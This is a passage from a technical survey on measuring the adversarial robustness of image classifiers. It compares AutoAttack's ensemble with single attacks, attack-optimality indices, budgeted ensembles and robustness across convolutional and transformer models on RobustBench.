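where RA_one is the robust accuracy under the attack a tester happened to choose, RA_best is the figure under the strongest single member of the ensemble, and RA_ens is the figure under the whole ensemble. For this network, the choice of attack accounts for 40.5 points and the union of the four attacks for 2.2. Both matter to someone testing an unfamiliar model, who doesn't know in advance which attack will be the strongest.

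### AutoAttack's results in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same picture. Of these, 43 came with training against ℓ∞ changes and 6 with training against ℓ2 changes. Most of the defences are now out of date, but the published tables list each attack's result beside the ensemble's, so they allow both comparisons for every model. Subtracting the ensemble's figure from that of its best member gives these gains:

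| Gain over the best single member | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 points | 32 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 points | 9 |
| 0.5 to 1 point | 3 |
| 1.09 to 2.17 points | 5 |

The median gain from combining attacks is 0.02 percentage points, or two images in a test set of 10,000. The largest gain, 2.17 points, is for the network described above. For all six models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the ensemble caused no more misclassifications than targeted Auto-PGD alone, to the precision of the published figures.

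However, the best member was not always the same attack:

| Attack run alone | Models on which it was best or joint best | Largest overestimate, compared with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0 | 89.5 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 35 | 13.8 points |
| FAB, targeted | 6 | 60.8 points |
| Square Attack | 10 | 88.6 points |

Targeted Auto-PGD is the safest single choice, but using it alone would have overestimated robustness by more than one point on 11 of the 49 models. Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on most CIFAR-10 models but the strongest on nearly all the MNIST models.

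Cross-entropy Auto-PGD overestimated robustness by more than 10 points on ten models. The worst case was a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.5% accuracy under this attack and 0% under targeted Auto-PGD. Errors this large can reverse model rankings. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, that network had the highest robust accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. The model ranked second under cross-entropy Auto-PGD fell from 71.4% to 36.5% under AutoAttack, while another model fell only from 61.7% to 59.5%.

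AutoAttack also measured lower robustness than the models' developers had reported in 48 of the 49 cases. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Since the best single attack always came within 2.2 points of the ensemble, nearly all of the large differences came from replacing a weak attack with a strong one. The ensemble included a strong attack for every model, so nobody had to guess which one to use.

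Combining attacks lowered measured accuracy more on models with a random component. Croce and Hein tested six such models, three at two budgets, and accuracy was 0.4 to 3.8 points lower under the ensemble than under its strongest member. The largest difference was on a model that was 30.1% accurate under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, 31.9% under the DLR version and 26.3% under the two together. The two attacks gave almost equal accuracy but caused errors on noticeably different images.

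Some of that gain may be luck. For each picture, Croce and Hein kept whichever attack's result fooled the model most often over five runs. Suppose two attacked versions of a picture each fool a randomized model half the time. The version that does better over five runs will fool the model in 62% of them on average, although the two are equally effective. If the same runs are used to choose the version and to score it, the ensemble looks stronger than it is.

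### Newer single attacks come close to the ensemble

If an ensemble's main benefit is that it contains a strong attack, then a better single attack should remove most of the benefit. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested this on 29 of the highest-ranked ℓ∞ models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Their Probability Margin Attack raises

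$$L=p_{\max}-p_y$$

where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class and p_max is the highest probability it gives any wrong class. For the cat picture used earlier, this loss rises from −0.46 to 0.19 as the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Its gradient is a weighted mixture of two others: one pushes the picture away from the correct class, and one pulls it towards the leading wrong class. One attack therefore does some of the work that AutoAttack divides between its untargeted and targeted members.

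The new attack gave robust accuracy within 0.37 points of the AutoAttack ensemble's on all 29 models, in about 3% of the running time, and it equalled or beat the ensemble on three. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy was much less reliable. On one ImageNet model, it gave a robust accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 58.3% under AutoAttack.

Xie and colleagues then added 16 more attacks, one after another, on the ten CIFAR-10 models. Together, the 16 attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points on nine of the models and by 1.36 points on the tenth, from 68.43% to 67.07%. The tenth model also had the largest gap between cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack, at 6.9 points.

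Targeted Auto-PGD was the most useful addition. The resulting pair of attacks gave lower measured robustness than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. For leading adversarially trained models, two well-chosen attacks can therefore replace the four in AutoAttack. But the models all came from the top of a leaderboard that ranks by AutoAttack, so few of them are likely to have the flaws AutoAttack exposes.

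### What the later attacks add, and what they cost

Melis and colleagues switched on AutoAttack's component attacks one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. Three had adversarial training, and the fourth used k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is unreliable for guiding an attack.

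Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 fell as follows:

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 (transformer) | k-winners-take-all ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% |

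On the three adversarially trained networks, targeted Auto-PGD lowered measured robustness by a further 1.5 to 3.6 points. FAB and Square Attack, which ran next, lowered it by almost nothing more. Under ℓ2, targeted Auto-PGD lowered it by a further 1.1 to 1.8 points, and the last two attacks found no additional failures.

On the WideResNet, the last two attacks raised the running time from about 9 minutes to 41 but did not change the robustness estimate. On the k-winners-take-all network, however, skipping Square Attack would have left the estimate almost twice as high.

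Melis and colleagues would reserve the full ensemble for cases where a tester suspects gradient masking. A large gap between the results of the two versions of Auto-PGD may be a sign of masking. In their table, the gap was 11.3 points on the masked network and no more than 3.6 on the others. The study included only one masked network, so this pattern may not hold more generally.

Random starting points and averaging over repeated gradients usually changed the final result on the adversarially trained networks by 0.1 points or less, and sometimes made the attack weaker. Neither technique would have replaced Square Attack on the masked network, where no combination of the three gradient attacks brought robust accuracy below 23%.

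### The attack frontier: how close is an attack to the best known?

All these comparisons measure an attack against a few others at one perturbation budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader comparison, which Scionis and colleagues developed further in 2026. This method runs a large pool of attacks on a model and records the smallest successful change any attack makes to each image. These changes form the attack frontier.

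Take a model that classifies four pictures correctly, and two attacks that find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

At a budget of 2/255, A breaks one picture and B breaks none. At 8/255, B breaks all four and A only three. Which attack looks stronger depends on the budget, so the yardstick uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Writing ρ_a(ε) for the robust accuracy that attack a gives at budget ε, the area under its curve is

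$$\text{AUREC}_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. The attack optimality index compares this area with the frontier's:

$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\text{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\text{AUREC}_{a^*}}$$

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images and a* is the frontier. An attack that never succeeds leaves an area of ρ(0)ε_min, so the index is the area a given attack removes divided by the area the frontier removes.

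In the example, ε_min is 8 and ρ(0) is 1. The area under each curve equals the average of the four smallest changes, counting any change above 8 as 8. The areas are 5 for A, 5.5 for B and 4.75 for the frontier. A's index is therefore 3/3.25, or 92%, and B's is 2.5/3.25, or 77%. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller change each time gives an index of 100%.

Cinà and colleagues scored 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. None reached 100% on average across models, so even the best attack for each norm missed smaller changes that another attack found. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% under ℓ0, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞.

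The same scores show that a poor implementation can lower an attack's score more than a poor choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26% because it used five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could explore smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one library's Auto-PGD, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 97%, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%. Reporting only the name "Auto-PGD" therefore leaves out settings that can greatly change the result.

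An index of 100% means that an attack matches the best of the pool, not that it finds the smallest change possible. Scionis and colleagues pooled only gradient attacks. On the k-winners-take-all network, such a pool could score close to 100% and still miss adversarial examples that Square Attack finds. They acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients.

### Building an ensemble to a fixed budget

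Running the whole pool on every new model would be slow, so Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller ensembles that stay close to the frontier. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD they adapted to search for the smallest change. They ran each attack both without a target and aimed at nine wrong classes. Where the attack allowed it, they also ran it from five additional random starts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, each a forward or backward pass through the network.

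The selection is greedy, like AutoAE's. At every step, it gives one attack a larger allowance, choosing the change with the highest gain per query:

$$g=\frac{\overline{\text{AOI}}(\text{after})-\overline{\text{AOI}}(\text{before})}{\text{queries added}}$$

where the bar denotes an average over the models used to build the ensemble. It stops when the total allowance runs out or no change helps.

This selection is based on closeness to the frontier at every perturbation budget, while AutoAE's is based on success at a single budget. A weak attack can again contribute with few queries. In the ℓ1 ensembles, for example, the main run of an attack called FMN gets 100 queries, compared with 1,000 for each main run of Auto-PGD.

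Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. The average index on the new models stayed within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17, so the selection generalized beyond the models used to build it. Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average index on the new models modestly, from 97.8% to 98.9% under ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% under ℓ2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% under ℓ∞.

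### How the new ensembles compare with AutoAttack

The numbers below are the differences in robust accuracy between AutoAttack and the new ensemble on the 13 new models at the usual perturbation budgets. A positive number means the new ensemble gave the lower accuracy, making it the stronger test.

| Queries per picture | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | −0.9 points | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| 8,000 | +0.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
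| 12,000 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| AutoAttack's own average | about 1,600 queries | about 4,300 | about 5,100 |

With 12,000 queries, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ2, on 10 under ℓ1 and on 5 under ℓ∞, but they used more computation. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, so it needs few queries on weak models. The new ensembles needed several times as many queries as AutoAttack to beat it under ℓ1, but under ℓ2 they beat it with 4,000, slightly fewer than its average.

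Three ImageNet models account for most of the ℓ2 advantage. Their robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, from 31.6% to 27.4% and from 31.4% to 27.5%. Without them, the average gain would be 0.7 points instead of 1.5. All three were trained against ℓ∞ changes, not ℓ2. On the study's four ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack's ℓ2 figures therefore look reliable for models trained under ℓ2 and somewhat too high for some models trained under another norm.

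The shortfall under ℓ∞ is tiny. Scionis and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 images, so 0.2 points is two images. Most research on attacks and defences has used ℓ∞, and new attacks have little room to improve on those in AutoAttack there. The comparison at a single budget also favours AutoAttack somewhat, because Scionis and colleagues selected their ensembles to do well over the whole curve.

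Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query ensembles did better, with an optimality index at least as high as AutoAttack's on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. This comparison is biased the other way, against AutoAttack. Each AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

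### Model rankings change with the budget

Testing at a single budget can also mislead a team choosing between models. On CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues compared a model trained against ℓ∞ changes with one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. Under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ℓ∞-trained model had 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the other model. At larger budgets the order reversed, because the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy fell faster.

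When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 models moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten models moved at least two places.

Counting how many places models move in the ranking exaggerates the instability, because many models are nearly tied. At the usual ℓ2 budget, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a shift of two points could move one of them past the other four. The reversal between the two models above is more serious because it overturned a lead of 12 points.

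To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues built a frontier for defences. For each picture, they took the largest change that any model in the set withstood, as measured by the ensemble, and drew the curve of an imaginary model that did this well on every picture. A model's defence optimality index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. Under ℓ2, the model trained against three norms and its rival nearly tie, at 60.4% and 59.5%.

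The index is useful for comparing models overall, but it gives equal weight to every budget, including changes large enough for anyone to notice. A company worried about barely visible changes would be right to prefer the rival model. Unlike the index, the full curve shows at which budgets each model is stronger.

Curves also let a tester stop early, because more queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below that of an established model tested with 12,000, it will stay below, and the tester can skip the remaining 8,000 queries.

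### Why the gains are small on some models and large on others

Suppose attack A leaves a model with a robust accuracy of s, and the true figure is r. Adding attack B lowers the measurement by

$$s\times P(\text{B succeeds}\mid\text{A failed})\;\le\; s-r$$

However many attacks a tester adds, the total gain can't exceed s − r, the amount by which A overestimated the model.

The makers of one MNIST model in the 2020 evaluation had proved that it would classify at least 93.32% of the test images correctly after any change within the perturbation budget. Its measured robust accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack alone and 93.96% under AutoAttack, so no attack within that budget could lower the AutoAttack figure by more than another 0.64 points. Under FAB alone, the figure was 96.84%. AutoAttack's result was 2.9 points lower than FAB's, out of a possible 3.5 at most.

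Adding attacks also can't lower measured robustness much when a model has almost none. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack takes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves few correct answers for further attacks to remove.

Combining attacks lowers measured robustness substantially only when a model can be broken on many images and the first attack fails on them. This closely fits the 2020 results, in which cross-entropy Auto-PGD overestimated robustness by more than 20 points on nine of the 49 models. The ensemble beat its best member by more than one point on five models, all among those nine. On the other 40, it never gained more than 0.72 points. When one common attack fails against a model, the others also seem to do poorly, and they fail on different images.

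But combining attacks isn't always the best use of extra computation on such models. FAB never fooled one of the five, a k-winners-take-all network. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and the full ensemble to 18.5%. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts on 500 of the pictures, and accuracy fell to 8.0%. Running Square Attack for longer exposed far more failures than adding the other three attacks had.

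## How do ordinary pretrained models fare, and does the model family matter?

Most pretrained image models have no defence against adversarial attacks and fail almost completely at the usual budgets. Croce and colleagues include two such models in the RobustBench list for reference. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of ImageNet images correctly, but 0.00% when AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 drops from 94.78% to 0.00% with either ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 or ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5.

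A single attack can do nearly all of this damage. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Robin Hesse and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on 326 public ImageNet models, with a budget of 8/255. Under the stronger of the two attacks, the standard ResNet-50 kept at most about 3% of its correct answers, so adding other attacks to that one could do little further damage. When they also ran AutoAttack, the models kept 4% of their correct answers on average, excluding the top and bottom tenth of the models.

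A tester can therefore roughly predict a standard model's score at these budgets before running any tests, but needs a finer measurement to choose between two standard models.

### Telling apart models that all score zero

Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds these smallest successful changes on five pictures, in units of 1/255:

| Model | Smallest changes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.62 |
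| Q | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.22 |

Counting the pictures whose smallest change exceeds each budget gives an error-distance curve for each model:

| Budget | P's robust accuracy | Q's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5/255 | 60% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 20% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

An attacker has to change P's pictures nearly three times as much on average, but this difference shows only at perturbation budgets of about 1/255 or less. The models look identical at the usual ImageNet budget.

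Staying at 4/255 and using a weaker attack instead, so that some pictures survive, risks ranking the models wrongly. If the attack's gradient vanishes on three of Q's pictures, Q scores 60% and P scores 0%, which reverses the true order. The 60% measures how often the gradient vanished, not how far Q's pictures are from an error.

P's advantage also matters little in practice, because P already fails on four out of five images at a perturbation of 1/255, a single step in an 8-bit image.

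### A score built from two attacks

Hesse and colleagues wanted to compare standard models with one another, and AutoAttack left too few correct answers for that. They therefore used the two simpler attacks and combined the results in one score:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A}\times\frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}}$$

Here A is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the other two terms are the accuracies under each attack. If a model is 80% accurate on unaltered pictures, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD, it keeps shares of 0.5 and 0.125 of its original accuracy, and its score is 0.25. Running the two attacks as an ensemble would give a share of 0.125 at most. This kind of average always lies between the two shares, so a model gains credit for resisting the weaker attack. The 3% quoted above for the standard ResNet-50 is this score, so at least one of its two shares must be 0.03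 or lower.

Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy can also change how models rank. A model with 60% clean accuracy and 30% under attack scores 0.5, while a model with 80% and 36% scores 0.45, even though it classifies more of the attacked images correctly.

PGD ran for ten steps. The published formula changes every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 at each step and omits the projection that would keep the total change within that budget, so it is unclear how much the attack actually changed the images. The stated budget is already twice the usual one for ImageNet.

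The table below gives average scores for groups of models, along with the AutoAttack results that Hesse and colleagues added as a check. Each row compares groups of equal size.

| Comparison | Models per group | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional: ImageNet-1k → larger ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Transformers: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
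| Standard → adversarially trained | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, new final layer only | 13 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.06 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, then fully fine-tuned | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Supervised → semi-supervised | 13 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Older recipes → "A1" recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Supervised → image-text, similar backbone | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |
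| Convolutional → transformer | 46 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.20 |

Supervised models learn from labelled images, semi-supervised models from a mix of labelled and unlabelled images, and self-supervised models such as DINO only from unlabelled images. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, note that DINO's successor, DINOv2, can learn from any collection of images. A1 is a 2021 training recipe that uses 600 passes through the data, heavy alteration of the training images and a loss designed for images with several labels.

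### Does the score hold up against AutoAttack?

Adversarially trained models keep 0.52 of their correct answers under FGSM and PGD but 0.68 under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger test, probably because it was run with a smaller perturbation budget. Hesse and colleagues don't state the budget they used for AutoAttack, but their figures for five adversarially trained models are within 0.02 of what RobustBench's results at 4/255 imply. For example, the most robust Swin-B on RobustBench has 76.16% clean accuracy and 56.16% robust accuracy, a share of 0.74, which matches Hesse and colleagues' figure.

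That makes the result for the A1 recipe more striking. AutoAttack, probably with half the budget, left these models with 5% of their correct answers, while the combined score from the other two attacks, FGSM and PGD, was 0.47. PGD must have done badly here, because FGSM can leave a share of at most 1, so an average score of 0.47 means that PGD left an average share of at least 0.47², or 22%.

Most of the apparent gain from the improved training seems to come from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the training moves the decision boundary further from the images. If that were the main reason, many more images should have survived AutoAttack at a smaller budget, but the share rose only from 3% to 5%. The attacks may fail partly because the multi-label loss produces logits poorly suited to their cross-entropy loss, though the study did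 not test this.

The ResNet-50 results show how misleading the score can be. All these models share the same basic design:

| How the ResNet-50 learned | Clean accuracy | FGSM and PGD score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76% | 0.03 |
| Semi-supervised | 79% | 0.16 |
| DINO, new final layer only | 75% | 0.17 |
| Adversarial training | 64% | 0.36 |
| DINO, then fully fine-tuned | 78% | 0.45 |
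| A1 recipe | 80% | 0.55 |

A1 models keep 5% of their correct answers on average under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps 55%, based on its RobustBench robust accuracy of 34.96%. A team that relied on this table would still choose the A1 model, because it appears there to be both more accurate and more robust.

An ensemble adds nothing on standard models as long as the first attack works. The main exception is an ordinary downloadable model trained with an unusual loss, where FGSM and PGD can both fail. A stronger set of attacks then removes most of the apparent robustness. Hesse and colleagues don't report AutoAttack's results for each attack separately, so one better attack might have been enough.

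They conclude that almost none of their findings would change under AutoAttack. That is fair for the direction of most comparisons, but not for their size. The advantages of semi-supervised training and of fully fine-tuned self-supervised models disappear, and the A1 advantage shrinks from 0.35 to 0.02. Across all 326 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.64, where 1 means the same order. They had a sound reason to avoid AutoAttack at a large budget, but strong attacks at much smaller budgets would have solved the problem without favoring models on which the attacks fail.

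The finding that more training data makes transformers less robust is better supported, because the drop remains when the scores are not divided by clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was 81% with ImageNet-1k and 84% with ImageNet-21k, and multiplying the average scores by these figures gives about 17% and 14% of pictures correct under attack. Under AutoAttack, the results are about 7% and 4%. But the statistical evidence is weak (p below 0.2 for the score and below 0.1 for AutoAttack), and some of the paired models came from different teams and had different training recipes. The drop is also only about three pictures in a hundred, which is a poor reason to reject a more accurate model.

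Image-text models do worse than supervised models with similar backbones on both measures, and keep only 1% of their correct answers under AutoAttack. CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests on sketches and stylised pictures, where these models do very well.

### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Early studies concluded that transformers were more robust to attacks, but the models they compared differed in training as well as design. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two networks of similar capacity, the transformer DeiT-S and ResNet-50, with the same optimiser, training schedule and data augmentation. With the transformer's training recipe, ResNet-50 was just as robust as DeiT-S under PGD, AutoAttack and an attack that uses patches of texture. The transformer kept its advantage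 only on images unlike the training set, such as corrupted or stylised ones.

Hesse and colleagues point out that this experiment covered one model from each family. Their own comparison has 46 entries per family, matches the models' sizes to within a million weights and excludes convolutional designs from before 2020. Both families average 81% accuracy, but under attack transformers score 0.20 and convolutional networks score 0.11.

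This broader comparison doesn't match training recipes, and it lists several convolutional networks more than once. The results table doesn't mark the difference in robustness as statistically significant, and Hesse and colleagues urge caution. The AutoAttack check doesn't help, because its figures for this row are identical to the originals, which looks like a copying error. The rows on training data are a rough substitute, though their groups aren't matched either. Under AutoAttack, transformers trained on ImageNet-1k keep 9% and convolutional networks 3%, but with ImageNet-21k the figures are 5% and 4%.

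Results for individual models suggest that family explains less of the variation in scores than training. OpenAI trained five CLIP models in the study on the same collection of captioned pictures. The two convolutional models score 0.29 and 0.26, and the three transformers score 0.03, 0.05 and 0.32. Four other teams trained the largest transformer design, ViT-L/14, on their own data, and their versions score between 0.01 and 0.13. AutoAttack reduces the scores of image-text models to almost zero, so some of these differences may again be failures of FGSM and PGD. Either way, the gap of 0.09 between family averages is small compared with the range within a single design.

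### Adversarially trained models on RobustBench

Adversarially trained models allow a better comparison of the families, because they have enough robustness to measure at the usual budgets. RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same input and don't run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and also report any lower robust accuracy found by another attack.

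The list that comes with the RobustBench software has 29 adversarially robust ImageNet models. These are the best entries for each main design, at 4/255:

| Design | Family | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | Both, mixed | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | Mostly transformer | 76.30% | 54.66% |
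| RaWideResNet-101-2 | Convolutional | 73.44% | 48.94% |
| XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 64.02% | 34.96% |

A transformer leads, but the best convolutional network is only 1.2 points behind. No image-text model appears on the list. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a WideResNet leads with 73.71% robust accuracy, and the best transformer reaches 57.58%. Many of the leading WideResNets were trained on extra AI-generated images, so the CIFAR-10 list doesn't compare the families on equal terms.

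Two teams trained both families in similar ways. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, proposed one training scheme for use across architectures. The developers of ARES, another robustness benchmark, trained large and medium-sized models of both families. RobustBench gives these robust accuracies:

| Training | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, smaller | ConvNeXt-T, 49.46% | ViT-S, 48.08% |
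| Singh and colleagues, larger | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14% | ViT-B, 54.66% |
| ARES, medium | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% | Swin-B, 56.16% |
| ARES, large | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% | Swin-L, 59.56% |

ConvNeXt scores about 1.4 points higher than ViT and 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than Swin. The comparison with ViT doesn't isolate the model family, because Singh and colleagues also gave their ViTs convolutional first layers. Still, all four gaps are small compared with the effect of training. The list has four versions of Swin-B from four teams, with robust accuracies of 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%.

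Differences of a point or two may also depend on which pictures are used for testing. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracy for two of the ARES models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with Swin-L at 62.3% and ConvNeXt-L at 60.1%. On RobustBench, whose instructions for ImageNet specify 5,000 pictures, the same models score 59.6% and 58.5%, so Swin-L's lead is 1.1 points rather than 2.2.

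The same study allows a check on whether an ensemble exposes more failures in one family. It compares AutoAttack with 100 steps of PGD on four adversarially trained models:

| Model | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |

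Convolutional networks have both the largest difference between PGD and ensemble results and one tied for the smallest. The difference seems to shrink as robustness rises, whatever the model family, though this pattern is tentative because it rests on only four models. Testing with PGD alone would overrate the weaker models most, making the models look closer in robustness than they are.

Reznik and colleagues then tested whether either family classifies pictures more as people do, a difference that robust accuracy might hide. They used an image generator and a gradient-free search to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models favoured different labels, usually with high confidence. Sixty people chose between the two labels for the pictures. Exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each person's choice, so the average agreement has to be 50%. Individual models could still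 have scored higher or lower, but all four agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Other participants' majority choice predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. An analysis that included confidence found a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks only.

### What robust models give up in clean accuracy

On ImageNet, robust models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard models of the same design, but the difference varies widely. Bunzel found one robust model that lost 20.5 points and another that was 0.4 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. The ten most robust models average 77.9% clean accuracy, which is 4.6 points below the median of published ImageNet results without extra training data and 13.1 points below the best published result, 91.0%.

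For older designs, even a comparison with the same architecture can understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Bunzel takes the standard figures from the original training recipes where possible, and newer recipes produce more accurate models. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench is 12.5 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on the same list, and about 16 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 trained with the newer A1 recipe.

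Mixing two networks recovers some of the lost accuracy. The combination of ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L is 2.9 points more accurate on unaltered images than the best single Swin-L, but it is 1.2 points less robust and every image has to pass through both networks.

The loss may also be specific to classification. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested CLIP and DINO models on predicting which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. Versions fine-tuned to resist ℓ∞ attacks did better than the originals even on unaltered pictures.

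For classification, whether the exchange pays depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a standard model always fails on attacked pictures, and let a_s and a_r be the clean accuracies of the standard and robust models and r the robust accuracy. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall if the share of attacked pictures exceeds

$$q=\frac{a_s-a_r}{(a_s-a_r)+r}$$

For the two ResNet-50s on RobustBench, the threshold is 12.5/(12.5 + 34.96), or 26%. With Bunzel's ImageNet averages (a loss of 8.52 points and a robust accuracy of 46.69%), it is 15%. Few services face attacks on that scale, but an error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If it does ten times the harm, the threshold for the ResNet-50s falls to about 3.5%.

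## Does robustness to one kind of image change carry over to others?

Robustness to one kind of image change carries over only partly to others. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models, and the one that came first over the whole ℓ∞ curve is 66.7% accurate at the usual ℓ∞ budget but 7.8% accurate at the usual ℓ1 budget. If an attacker could choose the kind of change for each image, this model's accuracy would be at most 7.8%. Separate tests don't measure how much lower it would be, because that depends on how many of the images that survive the ℓ1 attack also survive the others.

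### What separate tests say about a union

Let S₁ to Sₙ be the sets of attacked pictures that n threat models permit. Robust accuracy under their union is

$$\text{RA}_{\cup}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{ for every } x'\in S_1(x_i)\cup\dots\cup S_n(x_i)\big]$$

A picture counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every kind of change, so the union figure can't be higher than the lowest separate figure. It is as low as possible when no picture fails under more than one kind of change, because the failure rates then add up. With RA_k as the robust accuracy under kind k alone,

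$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{k}(1-\text{RA}_k)\Big)\;\le\;\text{RA}_{\cup}\;\le\;\min_k \text{RA}_k$$

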